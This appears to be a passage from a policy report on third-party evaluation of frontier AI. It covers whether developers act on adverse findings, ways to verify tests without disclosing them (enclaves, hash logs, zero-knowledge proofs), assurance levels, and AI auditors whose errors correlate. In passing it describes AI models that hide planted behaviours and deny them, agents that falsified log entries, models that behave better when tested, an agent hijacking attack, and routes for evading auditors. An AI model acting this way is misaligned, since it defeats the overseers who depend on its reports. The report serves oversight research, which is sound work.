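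In an essay written in a personal capacity six weeks before the assessment appeared, Cotra objects more broadly to relying on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Experts therefore need to see each other's evidence to develop better methods, and safety standards can't mature unless they do. A redacted report may be enough for someone who has to decide this month, but it gives other researchers little to build on.

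Summaries also lose their qualifications as others repeat them. The Associated Press story on Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), reported in one sentence that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". METR's estimate concerned well-specified tasks, used a baseline from March 2024 to October 2025, and had a range from 1.3 to 3. Someone who read only the AP's sentence would have learned METR's best guess but not how uncertain it was.

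An overseer with legal powers can do more with METR's report than an ordinary reader can, because it can use the table of missing evidence as a list of what to request. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. Members of Congress would then have the evidence about bottlenecks and forecasts, but most would need to hire someone to explain it.

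## Does anyone act on the findings?

A member of Congress who obtained METR's full report on Anthropic would still have to decide what to do about it. So far, there is little public evidence that anyone acts on findings about frontier models.

### What happened to 211 adverse findings

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for such evidence. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

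To focus on findings that called for a response, the researchers kept 211 that were adverse, rested on empirical evidence, and concerned an identifiable model or developer. Each also had to describe something that might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' published safety frameworks. Of the 211, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

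The study counted a company as having responded if it publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The measure also had to be proportionate to the risk. The study found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

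Using the developers' own frameworks as the standard was sensible, because a company can't easily dismiss a hazard that its own policy treats as serious. Applying the frameworks still requires judgement, though. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) observes that they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, so two careful readers could disagree about whether a framework covers a given finding.

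### A fix and a general assurance

A case from 2025 would meet the study's definition of a response. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its users. An attacker who combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent could control the computer systems it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day and publicly credited CAISI.

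This finding was unusually easy to act on because CAISI could demonstrate the attack and OpenAI's engineers knew how to repair ordinary software. Nobody has a comparable repair for a model that behaves better when it suspects a test. Some of the 154 findings may have received no specific response because no adequate one existed, although a company could still have restricted access to the model.

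The response to a more recent government test was much vaguer. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reports that covert testers got common AI platforms to produce viable attack plans. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) adds that company officials generally said they would keep improving safety. That would not count as a response under the Belfer definition, because it names no change. (The GAO report came out too late for the study to include it.)

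The companies may also have made specific changes. But GAO's public summary labels the platforms A to D without disclosing which is which, so a reader could not match a company's announcement to a result. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) notes that the British institute has also published anonymised findings on four leading models. Anonymity may make companies more willing to cooperate, but it also means no particular company has to explain its results.

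### What the 86% cannot show

The study measured public documentation, and a company can fix a problem without announcing it. It may not want to draw attackers' attention to the flaw, or it may include the fix in its next model without mentioning who found the problem. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' reports on new models often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, which would make such a fix hard to trace.

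If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, they would have responded to 102 of the 179, or 57%. If they had dealt with none, they would have responded to 14%. The public record does not show how many they dealt with, so the result does not mean that companies ignored 86% of the findings.

Errors of judgement by the researchers would probably matter less. They decided which findings posed a significant risk and which measures were proportionate, and a company might reasonably dispute some of those decisions. But even if they had wrongly rejected a good response in 15 of the 154 cases, 78% of the findings would still lack one. Companies also had less than three months to respond to the latest findings before the study appeared, which may explain a few cases.

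Other research based on public records has the same limitation. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their voluntary 2023 commitments to the White House, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average was 54%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%. A low score could mean that a company broke its promises or that it kept them without disclosing it. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 releases by leading Chinese developers. The developers could have tested the rest without publishing the results.

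The Belfer Center researchers conclude only that there is little public evidence of developers consistently responding in ways that others can attribute and verify. That is still a serious problem for an overseer. An official who has read an alarming report about a model needs to know whether the developer has fixed the fault before deciding what to do, and can't find out if the company keeps the fix private.

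### A record that would settle the matter

In software security, a publicly disclosed flaw usually receives an identifying number, which the software's maker can cite when it releases a repair. Customers can then look up whether a particular version is safe to use. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, an account of a 2024 workshop, notes that software security also has legal protections and rewards for people who report flaws, which general-purpose AI lacked.

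A comparable record for AI would need only a few entries for each finding:

- an identifying number, the version of the model tested, and the date the company received the finding;
- the company's dated answer, including its reasons if it disagreed or decided to do nothing;
- what the company changed, and in which version;
- the result of the same test before and after the change, and who ran it.

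With such a record, the Belfer researchers could have counted silent fixes and refusals separately. The company could withhold dangerous details from the public version and still show whether a finding was open or closed.

The last entry is the hardest to obtain. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* found that outside evaluators mostly test models after the developer has added safeguards, possibly because they have little access to earlier versions. An evaluator who sees only the safeguarded version can report how it behaves, but not how much the safeguards contributed. The evaluator also needs access again after a repair. Otherwise, the record would show a response but no independent confirmation that it worked, as would have happened with the repair to GPT-5.5's safeguards.

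Outsiders can check some responses without anyone's permission. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, made recommendations on responsible deployment of generative AI and reviewed six large developers' published policies six months later. According to its *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says*, none of the six had adopted the recommendations. The developers had no duty to follow a think tank's advice, and may have thought it was wrong. Because this method starts with a definite request and a date for checking, "no change" has a clear meaning. Outsiders can use it to check published policies but not changes inside a model.

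### Why a true finding may lead nowhere

Accurate findings may not lead to action, because everyone who receives them can have a plausible reason to leave the matter to someone else. Suppose the health official's chain works, and the official learns that the model can help with a dangerous pathogen. The official can delay the state laboratories' purchase but can't make the developer change the model, which remains available to everyone else. The developer could change it but doesn't have to respond to a report commissioned for somebody else. Legislators could give someone the power to order a change, but they may assume that the department is dealing with it.

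The earlier arithmetic also applies to this last step. The official in that example learned of 52% of hazards. If someone acts on only a quarter of the hazards the official learns of, the chain leads to action on 13% of all hazards. Perfecting the four earlier steps would raise this to 25%, whereas acting on half of what the official already learns would raise it to 26%. Better evaluation is therefore a poor investment on its own if hardly anyone acts on the results. (The 25% is invented. The Belfer figures could not supply it, because they cover what companies documented and not what overseers did.)

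The same problem can arise inside the developer. The Future of Life Institute found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority, so a finding may reach several teams without anyone being responsible for acting on it. Companies may also promise to listen to outsiders but not to respond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave an earlier version of Anthropic's framework 90% for sharing evaluation results with interested parties, but 50% for replication by third parties. Anthropic had committed to seeking input from outside experts but did not require anyone to replicate its results.

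An evaluation that leads to no action can be worse than no evaluation if the developer cites it as a sign of diligence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed outside assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. In Gujarat, by contrast, where the regulator could impose harsh penalties, the dirtiest plants cut their pollution once audits became accurate.

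### Duties to answer in other industries

The Belfer researchers compare AI evaluation with oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal mechanisms for response, repair, verification and follow-up. Drug regulation and air accident investigation do this in different ways.

American drug regulators learned from experience that an accurate finding does not guarantee prompt action. In 2000, a large trial found more heart attacks among patients taking the painkiller Vioxx than among those taking an older drug. The manufacturer, Merck, argued that the older drug might have protected patients' hearts. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not directly order a label change and had to negotiate with Merck, so the label did not mention the result until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004.

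Since Congress changed the law in 2007, a manufacturer has had 30 days to respond when the FDA tells it about new safety information that belongs on a label. It must propose new wording or explain why none is needed. If the FDA disagrees, the two sides have a limited time to discuss the matter, and then the agency can order the change. The manufacturer may appeal, but it can't prevent the order by delaying.

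European air accident investigators have less power and can't enforce their recommendations. Under a 2010 regulation, any recipient of a safety recommendation, such as an aircraft manufacturer, has 90 days to report what it has done or plans to do, or to give reasons for doing nothing. The investigators then have 60 days to say whether the answer is adequate. A separate aviation regulator can order changes to aircraft, so the investigators can concentrate on finding the cause of an accident without weighing the cost of every remedy.

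| | US drug labels | European air accidents | Outside findings on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | Manufacturer | Whoever receives the recommendation | Usually nobody |
| Deadline | 30 days | 90 days | Usually none |
| Acceptable answers | New wording, or reasons for none | Action taken or planned, or reasons for none | Up to the developer |
| Who judges the answer | FDA | The investigators | The evaluator, if it still has access |
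| If the answer is inadequate | FDA can order the change | Aviation regulator can order action | Usually nothing |

Requiring an organisation to respond to a finding does not guarantee that it will fix the problem. After a fatal collision in Connecticut in 1969, America's National Transportation Safety Board began recommending systems that stop trains automatically, but railways did not have to follow its advice. Congress required such systems on many main lines only in 2008, after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them in 2020. The board's repeated recommendations did leave a public record of what others had failed to do.

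The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving an overseer a comparable power over frontier models. If the Commission's own evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets it ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer that doesn't comply. A report from METR or a university does not trigger this power by itself. State powers to obtain reports, such as those in Illinois, determine who receives a finding more than who must act on it.

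AI is a harder case than drugs or aircraft in some respects. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) suggests clinical research and civil aviation as models, but acknowledges that AI capabilities change quickly and that people disagree more about what an evaluation should measure than about whether an aircraft is airworthy. A developer may therefore have good grounds to reject a finding, and requiring it to fix every reported fault would give weak research too much influence. Requiring only a reasoned answer would avoid most of this problem, because the developer could reply that the test was unsound and the evaluator could respond.

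The work would be manageable too. The 179 significant findings came out over 42 months, which is about four a month for the whole industry. A legal duty would encourage people to submit more, including trivial ones, so someone would have to decide which findings deserve an answer. State-appointed investigators do this for air accidents, and a government institute could do it for AI.

Developers and evaluators could agree on how to follow up on findings without waiting for a law. Their contracts already cover access and redactions, and could also require the developer to answer each serious finding in writing within 90 days and allow the evaluator to repeat its test after any repair.

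## Can evidence be checked without being disclosed?

To repeat a test after a repair, an evaluator usually has to send its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could read them and train the next model to answer them. Otherwise the developer has to give the evaluator the model, which was very expensive to build and could be misused if stolen. Redacted reports create a similar problem because readers have to trust someone else's account of evidence they cannot see. Cryptographers and hardware engineers have found ways to reduce this need for trust, and arms control researchers have worked on a very similar problem.

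### Inspecting a warhead without seeing its design

Suppose two countries agree to dismantle nuclear warheads. An inspector has to confirm that each object is a real warhead, but a good image of its interior would reveal the design. In 2014, the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to confirm this without revealing the design, by comparing each object with a warhead known to be genuine.

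1. The inspector picks the reference warhead, for example by choosing a missile at random on a military base, where a country is unlikely to keep dummies.
2. In private, the host country prepares two identical sets of neutron detectors and loads each detector with a secret starting count. If the agreed total is 1,000 and a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons through to a particular detector, the host loads 700.
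3. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object under test.
4. The host fires neutrons through both. If the object matches the reference, every detector ends at about 1,000. The inspector knew that number beforehand, so the readings reveal nothing about the design.

A dummy that let 450 neutrons through would leave the detector at 1,150. The host could try to hide this by loading 550 into the set meant for the dummy, but half the time the inspector would put that set behind the reference warhead, where it would end at 850. A host that cheated in ten rounds would escape detection about once in a thousand attempts (0.5¹⁰). Neutron counts also vary at random, so the host varies the starting counts to match, which keeps the noise from revealing information.

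The inspector still has to trust that the reference warhead is genuine. A match is also evidence only about the objects the host presented, and the host may have others in a warehouse. AI evaluators face both problems, because they need to know that the model they tested is the one in use and that the developer has no others.

### Tamper-evident logs

The simplest tool is a hash, a short digital fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one comma in the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can practically work backwards from the fingerprint to the file or find a second file with the same one. (If the file is short enough to guess, its owner adds a long random number first.)

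Publishing a document's fingerprint commits its owner to the contents without revealing them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that a funding agency publish fingerprints of its approved model, scoring rubric and prompts when it adopts its policy, so that it cannot change them later to suit a result. The laboratories that validated DNA software without defining an unacceptable error rate could have set one before testing and published its fingerprint, keeping the rate itself private until the tests were over.

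To protect a whole sequence of records, each new fingerprint also covers the one before it. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, uses this rule for a series of questions and answers:

fingerprint 40 = hash(fingerprint 39, question 40, answer 40)

If each fingerprint in a log is computed from a record and the previous fingerprint, altering record 40 changes its fingerprint and every later one. The log's owner could still alter a record and recompute the entire chain, so an outsider has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint, which doesn't require seeing any of the records. If the log arranges its fingerprints in a tree, the owner can later show that one record out of a million was in the log by disclosing that record and about 20 fingerprints (2²⁰ ≈ 1 million).

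The log can still be false from the start. Ghanem and Al-Bander score a system's own account of its behaviour as 0, ordinary logs under the provider's control as 1, and signed logs with an outside witness as 2. A witnessed log exposes changes made after the witness receives the fingerprint, but not a record the provider invented beforehand. It would also have preserved the entries that OpenAI's agents falsified in the Hugging Face case. To score 3, the record has to come from a computer that can prove which program produced it.

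### Running the test in a sealed computer

An enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. Two parties can use one to run a secret test on a secret model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
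2. When the enclave starts, it takes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads and encrypts everything in memory with a temporary key.
3. The chip signs the fingerprints. The developer and the evaluator each compare them with the fingerprints of software they trust, and check that the signed report is a fresh one.
4. The developer sends in the encrypted model and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions. The enclave runs only code that both have approved.
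5. The enclave releases the results to whichever party they agreed should have them, and then shuts down.

The signed report in step 3 is an attestation in the computing sense. To fake it or read the data, the company running the computer would normally have to conspire with the chip's manufacturer or find a flaw in the technology.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working version at the University of Cambridge and published its costs. They ran three standard benchmarks, with 500 prompts each, on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). Their headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of their run without an enclave. At 1.84 tokens per second, an answer of 200 tokens took nearly two minutes. Most of the extra cost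 came from the enclave's inability to use a GPU. The enclave cost about twice as much as the same number of ordinary processor cores.

Enclaves that include GPUs have since removed most of this penalty. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports a 4% to 8% loss of speed on NVIDIA's H100 chips. On the newer B200 chips, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that a model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% on four chips and 3% on eight, although other models lost 30% to 40% when poorly configured. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a stake in the technology, and they measured its speed but not its security.

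### The first test of a commercial model

In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that AVERI, a nonprofit institute for AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute had evaluated one of its commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, inside an enclave. AVERI used prompts from the industry group MLCommons that no model had processed before, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software coordinating the exchange, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither evaluator could see the model's parameters and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

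This was a big advance on a 2024 trial by OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes that trial as small. It used GPT-2, an openly available model, in place of Anthropic's own, and five rows of a public biology dataset.

Trask and colleagues publish neither the Gemini model's size nor its scores. The model was probably far smaller than the largest frontier models, because it ran on a single H100, whose 80 gigabytes of memory could hold at most about 40 billion parameters at the usual two bytes each. The researchers did not measure how much extra computation the enclave required, but cite NVIDIA's figure of less than 5%. They found legal agreements and code review to be a bigger obstacle than computing demands. Testing models with trillions of parameters will require linking many enclaves, which they have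 not yet tried.

The evaluators also had to trust Google more than the ideal procedure requires. Some of the code that runs the model was proprietary, and removing it would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI agreed to go ahead with code it could not fully inspect. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to confirm its fingerprint. Google's services signed and checked the attestation, and the enclave ran in Google's cloud. AVERI therefore relied partly on Google to protect its prompts from Google. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or OpenMined, disclose these gaps and plan to work on them. An enclave run by an unrelated cloud company, with an attestation the evaluator checks itself, would be much more convincing.

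Enclaves can also have flaws. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that used malicious interrupts and memory tampering. Running the same test on several manufacturers' hardware would make the result harder to fake, because each party could rely on the attestation it trusted most. But it would also make leaks more likely, since a single broken enclave could expose the model and the questions.

### Is it the model people use?

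Even a perfect test inside an enclave is of little use to the public if the developer sells a different model. Schnabl and colleagues therefore attach the test result to the model's fingerprint and publish both. When a customer later sends a prompt, a second enclave checks the fingerprint of the model it has loaded and stops if it doesn't match the tested model's. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate proposal, gets a similar result with a server that runs publicly readable code, computes the secret model's fingerprint and includes it in the signed evidence.

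When OpenAI repaired GPT-5.5's safeguards, the British institute could not properly test the final version. A customer could have used a fingerprint to see that the version on sale was not the one the institute had tested, though not whether the repair worked. The fingerprint would also have to cover the filters and hidden instructions around the model, because a developer can change how a system behaves without changing the model.

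The developer also has to agree to all of this. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that attestation cannot be used to verify a model without its provider's cooperation. It adds that commercial use would need a system for managing cryptographic keys that does not yet exist for AI. A law could require developers to cooperate, much as the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give auditors access.

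### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs or asking anyone to trust a chip. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model, then runs the test and produces a proof of a statement such as "the model with this fingerprint gave these answers to these questions". Anyone can check the proof, which reveals nothing about the model beyond that statement.

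Many of these proofs work by turning the whole calculation into an equation between two polynomials, which are identical only if every step is correct. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. The developer commits to the polynomials before learning which point the checker will use, and the checker picks one at random from a huge range. If the degree is a million and there are 10³⁸ possible points, a false calculation passes with a probability of at most

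10⁶ / 10³⁸ = 10⁻³²

Random numbers mixed into the polynomials hide the model's parameters. The checker still has to trust the mathematics and the software that carries it out.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. Schnabl and colleagues describe the method as orders of magnitude slower than their own. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported that they could prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for a benchmark of 500 prompts would take about five days on one machine, and many frontier models are far larger. Ghanem and Al-Bander think proofs at frontier scale are not ready for practical use.

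Zero-knowledge proofs also require an exact mathematical statement. Rowstron notes that they are poorly suited to questions such as whether a program really implements the method described in a paper. "The model gives no serious help with a pathogen" is the same kind of claim, because someone has to judge what counts as serious help. Rowstron's alternative is to put an AI auditor inside an enclave, where it can read the secret material and answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Even these short answers disclose something, since an outsider could ask "Is the first digit of the secret key 1?" and continue from there. Four possible answers carry at most two bits of information, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at

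40 × log₂ 4 = 80 bits

which is too little to reconstruct a 256-bit key, let alone a model. The enclave shows which auditor answered, but not that it judged correctly.

### Genuine evidence can be incomplete

None of these methods guarantees that the evidence is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this with measurements by Certisyn, a verification company that examined its own records of 3,413 web addresses. The company excluded 82 because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the software stopped reading at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its size limit. The other eight were compressed pages that it cut off at the same limit before unpacking them. An enclave would still have certified the fingerprints of these partial readings.

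Certisyn also found 298 pages whose fingerprints had changed between readings. A simpler check that compared only page lengths would have missed 294 of them, because their lengths had stayed exactly the same. These figures come from one company's account of its own system, so they show that such faults happen in practice but not how common they are elsewhere.

Ghanem and Al-Bander's statement of scope is meant to disclose gaps like these. They keep it separate from the 0-to-3 evidence grade because completeness and authenticity can vary independently. For example, someone can tamper with a complete record, and an enclave can certify a record that has gaps. The auditor's report gives the share of important records that have a statement of scope.

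For the health official's transcripts, the statement might read "300 of 1,000 test runs, excluding those that used web search". The official could then ask about the other 700. If the developer's software numbers each run and records the number in a witnessed log, the developer cannot delete a run without being noticed. But the developer could still run extra tests on a computer that does not write to the log.

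Publishing only selected results can mislead even when every result is genuine. Trask and colleagues cite a 2025 study, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which found that one frontier laboratory tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the top scorer. If all 27 had been equally good and their scores had differed only by chance, the best would still have scored about two standard deviations above the average. Even if an enclave had attested all 27 scores, the published one would have been just as misleading. Requiring developers to log every test publicly before it starts would expose this selection, as long as they could not run the same test elsewhere.

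### Choosing the right test

Authentic and complete evidence can still be irrelevant to what an audit is meant to establish. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a high grade on a badly designed audit provides only "well-attested irrelevance". Some of New York's hiring audits used scores from a random number generator, and an enclave could have proved that the auditor calculated the ratios from those scores correctly. The model may also recognise the test as easily inside an enclave as elsewhere.

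Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training their models on them, but it also stops other experts from pointing out that the questions are too easy or miss the real danger. Evaluators could partly solve this by publishing a random sample of the questions, or by publishing the whole set once they stop using it. If they had published a cryptographic fingerprint of the set beforehand, readers could confirm that these were the original questions.

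### Four levels of assurance

An overseer needs to know how much the auditors took on trust. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make this explicit. The costs are their rough estimates, and the last column gives their view at the time.

| Level | Typical length and cost | What the auditor still takes on trust | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Most of the company's statements, including that its practice matches its documents | Already |
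| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | That the areas sampled are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | That monitoring works as intended and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | That there are no unknown ways to evade the checks, compromised hardware supplies or undiscovered flaws in the cryptography | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

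At level 1, an auditor might report that it found no evidence in three weeks that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor would also repeat some of the company's own tests and interview staff to see whether the company follows its policies. At level 3, auditors have full access to every model and the authority to examine anything that concerns them. At level 4, auditors assume that the company may be trying to deceive them, so the audit also includes surprise inspections, several independent teams and tests of the hardware for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think that a safety agreement between the United States and China might need level 4. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

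METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic resembled level 2 in its length and its interviews, but it fell short in that METR did not run the unreleased models whose scores it relied on.

Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible for three related reasons. Auditors would struggle to confirm that nothing important is missing, since someone can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. They would also have to monitor the company continuously to keep their conclusions current, and much of the information they need is too sensitive to share freely. The Gemini trial did little about the first two problems but made progress on the third, because earlier tests of this kind had covered only small systems not in commercial use, as Brundage and colleagues noted in January.

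Accounting for a company's computing power can partly address the problem of missing information. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and can show what they were doing for 95% of a 90-day period. The unexplained 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips running the whole time, which limits the size of any model the company could have secretly trained on them. But copying a model onto a USB stick takes almost no computing power, so this method would not reveal it. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for employees who report concealment. For example, an employee could report that the developer withheld its 700 worst transcripts, which an auditor could not learn from a fingerprint of the other 300.

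## What changes when the intermediary is an AI?

An auditor who obtains every transcript from a developer still has to read them. According to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, an early study of nine models on 71 hacking exercises produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel. If each took five hours to read, one person would need about 18 years. Scores alone do not explain why an agent failed. One agent in the study refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and a pass rate does not distinguish those refusals from attempts where the agent was unable to do it.

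The American government's testing centre also decided that reading every transcript by hand was infeasible. CAISI (2025) gives each transcript to three AI reviewers with a list of known ways to cheat, averages their confidence on a scale of 1 to 10, and reports cases that average at least 5. If a reviewer that finds no cheating counts as zero, averaging excludes any transcript that only one reviewer flags, because even full confidence from that reviewer gives an average of only 3.3.

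AI systems also run the tests. In Petri, a tool developed by Anthropic, one model simulates a user and a setting for the model under test, and another scores the resulting transcript for bad behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK institute made it a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as a collaboration with the institute's staff. Users can write their own scenarios, but if Anthropic and the institute both rely on the 170 or so that come with the tool, both will miss whatever those scenarios leave out.

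### How much an AI auditor finds

AI auditors overlook a lot, although Alan Shark, who teaches at George Mason University, writes in Route Fifty's *AI auditing AI* that AI "doesn't get tired or overlook details". *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models to have hidden faults and then set an AI agent to find them. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was also trained not to confess to it. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses. Another AI system decided whether any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools.

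With an ordinary chat interface, the agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised the success rate to 58%. It used a helper model to write the openings of many different texts, which the model under test then continued outside the usual chat format. On the models hardest to audit, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools.

Extra evidence sometimes made the agent perform worse. When it could read summaries of Petri's tests, its success rate fell to 30.9%, partly because it asked far fewer questions of its own. The summaries for one model described the planted behaviour, which was growing enthusiasm during a conversation, but the agent misread this as flattery.

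These rates are a rough guide to what AI auditors can do now. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably find more. Some of the test models may also have shown little of their planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 related models and found that only seven clearly showed theirs, though these were smaller versions than those used for the main results. But faults planted by narrow training may be easier to detect than those that arise in ordinary training. The success rates also leave out false alarms, because every model had a planted behaviour, and even a successful run could leave an auditor with nine other guesses to rule out.

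AI auditors did better at comparing documents. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five models checked 50 bioinformatics test tasks for contradictions between the instructions, the reference solution and the scoring program. Human experts had separately found 24 problems. The best model found 13 of them and the five together found 20, for less than $15. All five also found that one reference solution silently dropped two samples, which the experts had not flagged. The models produced 383 findings, including duplicates, but the researchers needed less than an hour to sort through the 272 that didn't match the experts' list.

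If the five models' misses had been unrelated, all five would have missed only about one of the 24 problems, given their individual miss rates. Instead, all five missed the same four. That is too few to prove much, but larger studies have found the same pattern.

### Models that make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% that random choice would give. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that this overlap in errors may grow as models improve.

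An AI judge that makes the same error as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine judges, which graded 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

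AI judges often favour their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so an auditor gains little by deleting model names from transcripts. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found the bias in five of six judges and almost none in the sixth.

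Choosing AI judges from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The main test used 1,000 pairs of sentences and counted the majority view of 100 people on each pair as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so by the formula for the effective number of checkers, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes.

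All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and on 29 of those (9.1%) they were all wrong. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items. The panel was right 72% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge clearly beat the panel, but someone without the correct answers would not know which judge was best.

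The panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on a different task with definite answers. Its low value therefore does not seem to come only from people disagreeing about many of the sentences, which could make a judge "wrong" on a matter of taste. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli estimates that human panels on the same items were worth four to six votes.

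Choosing judges from different families helped less than one might expect. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.93 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels, found a larger benefit from mixing families, with correlations averaging 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 judge configurations were still worth only about 2.6 votes. None of these studies measured audits, so the exact figures may not carry over, but they give an overseer good reason not to count nine agreeing models as nine independent opinions.

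### Grading an audit's independence

Shared components are one of the three things that Ghanem and Al-Bander grade in their September 2026 scheme, in which the lowest grade counts.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the auditee's | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system itself or its operators | The same model, safeguards, tools and hosting | The system itself |
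| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, by inventing records before logging them |
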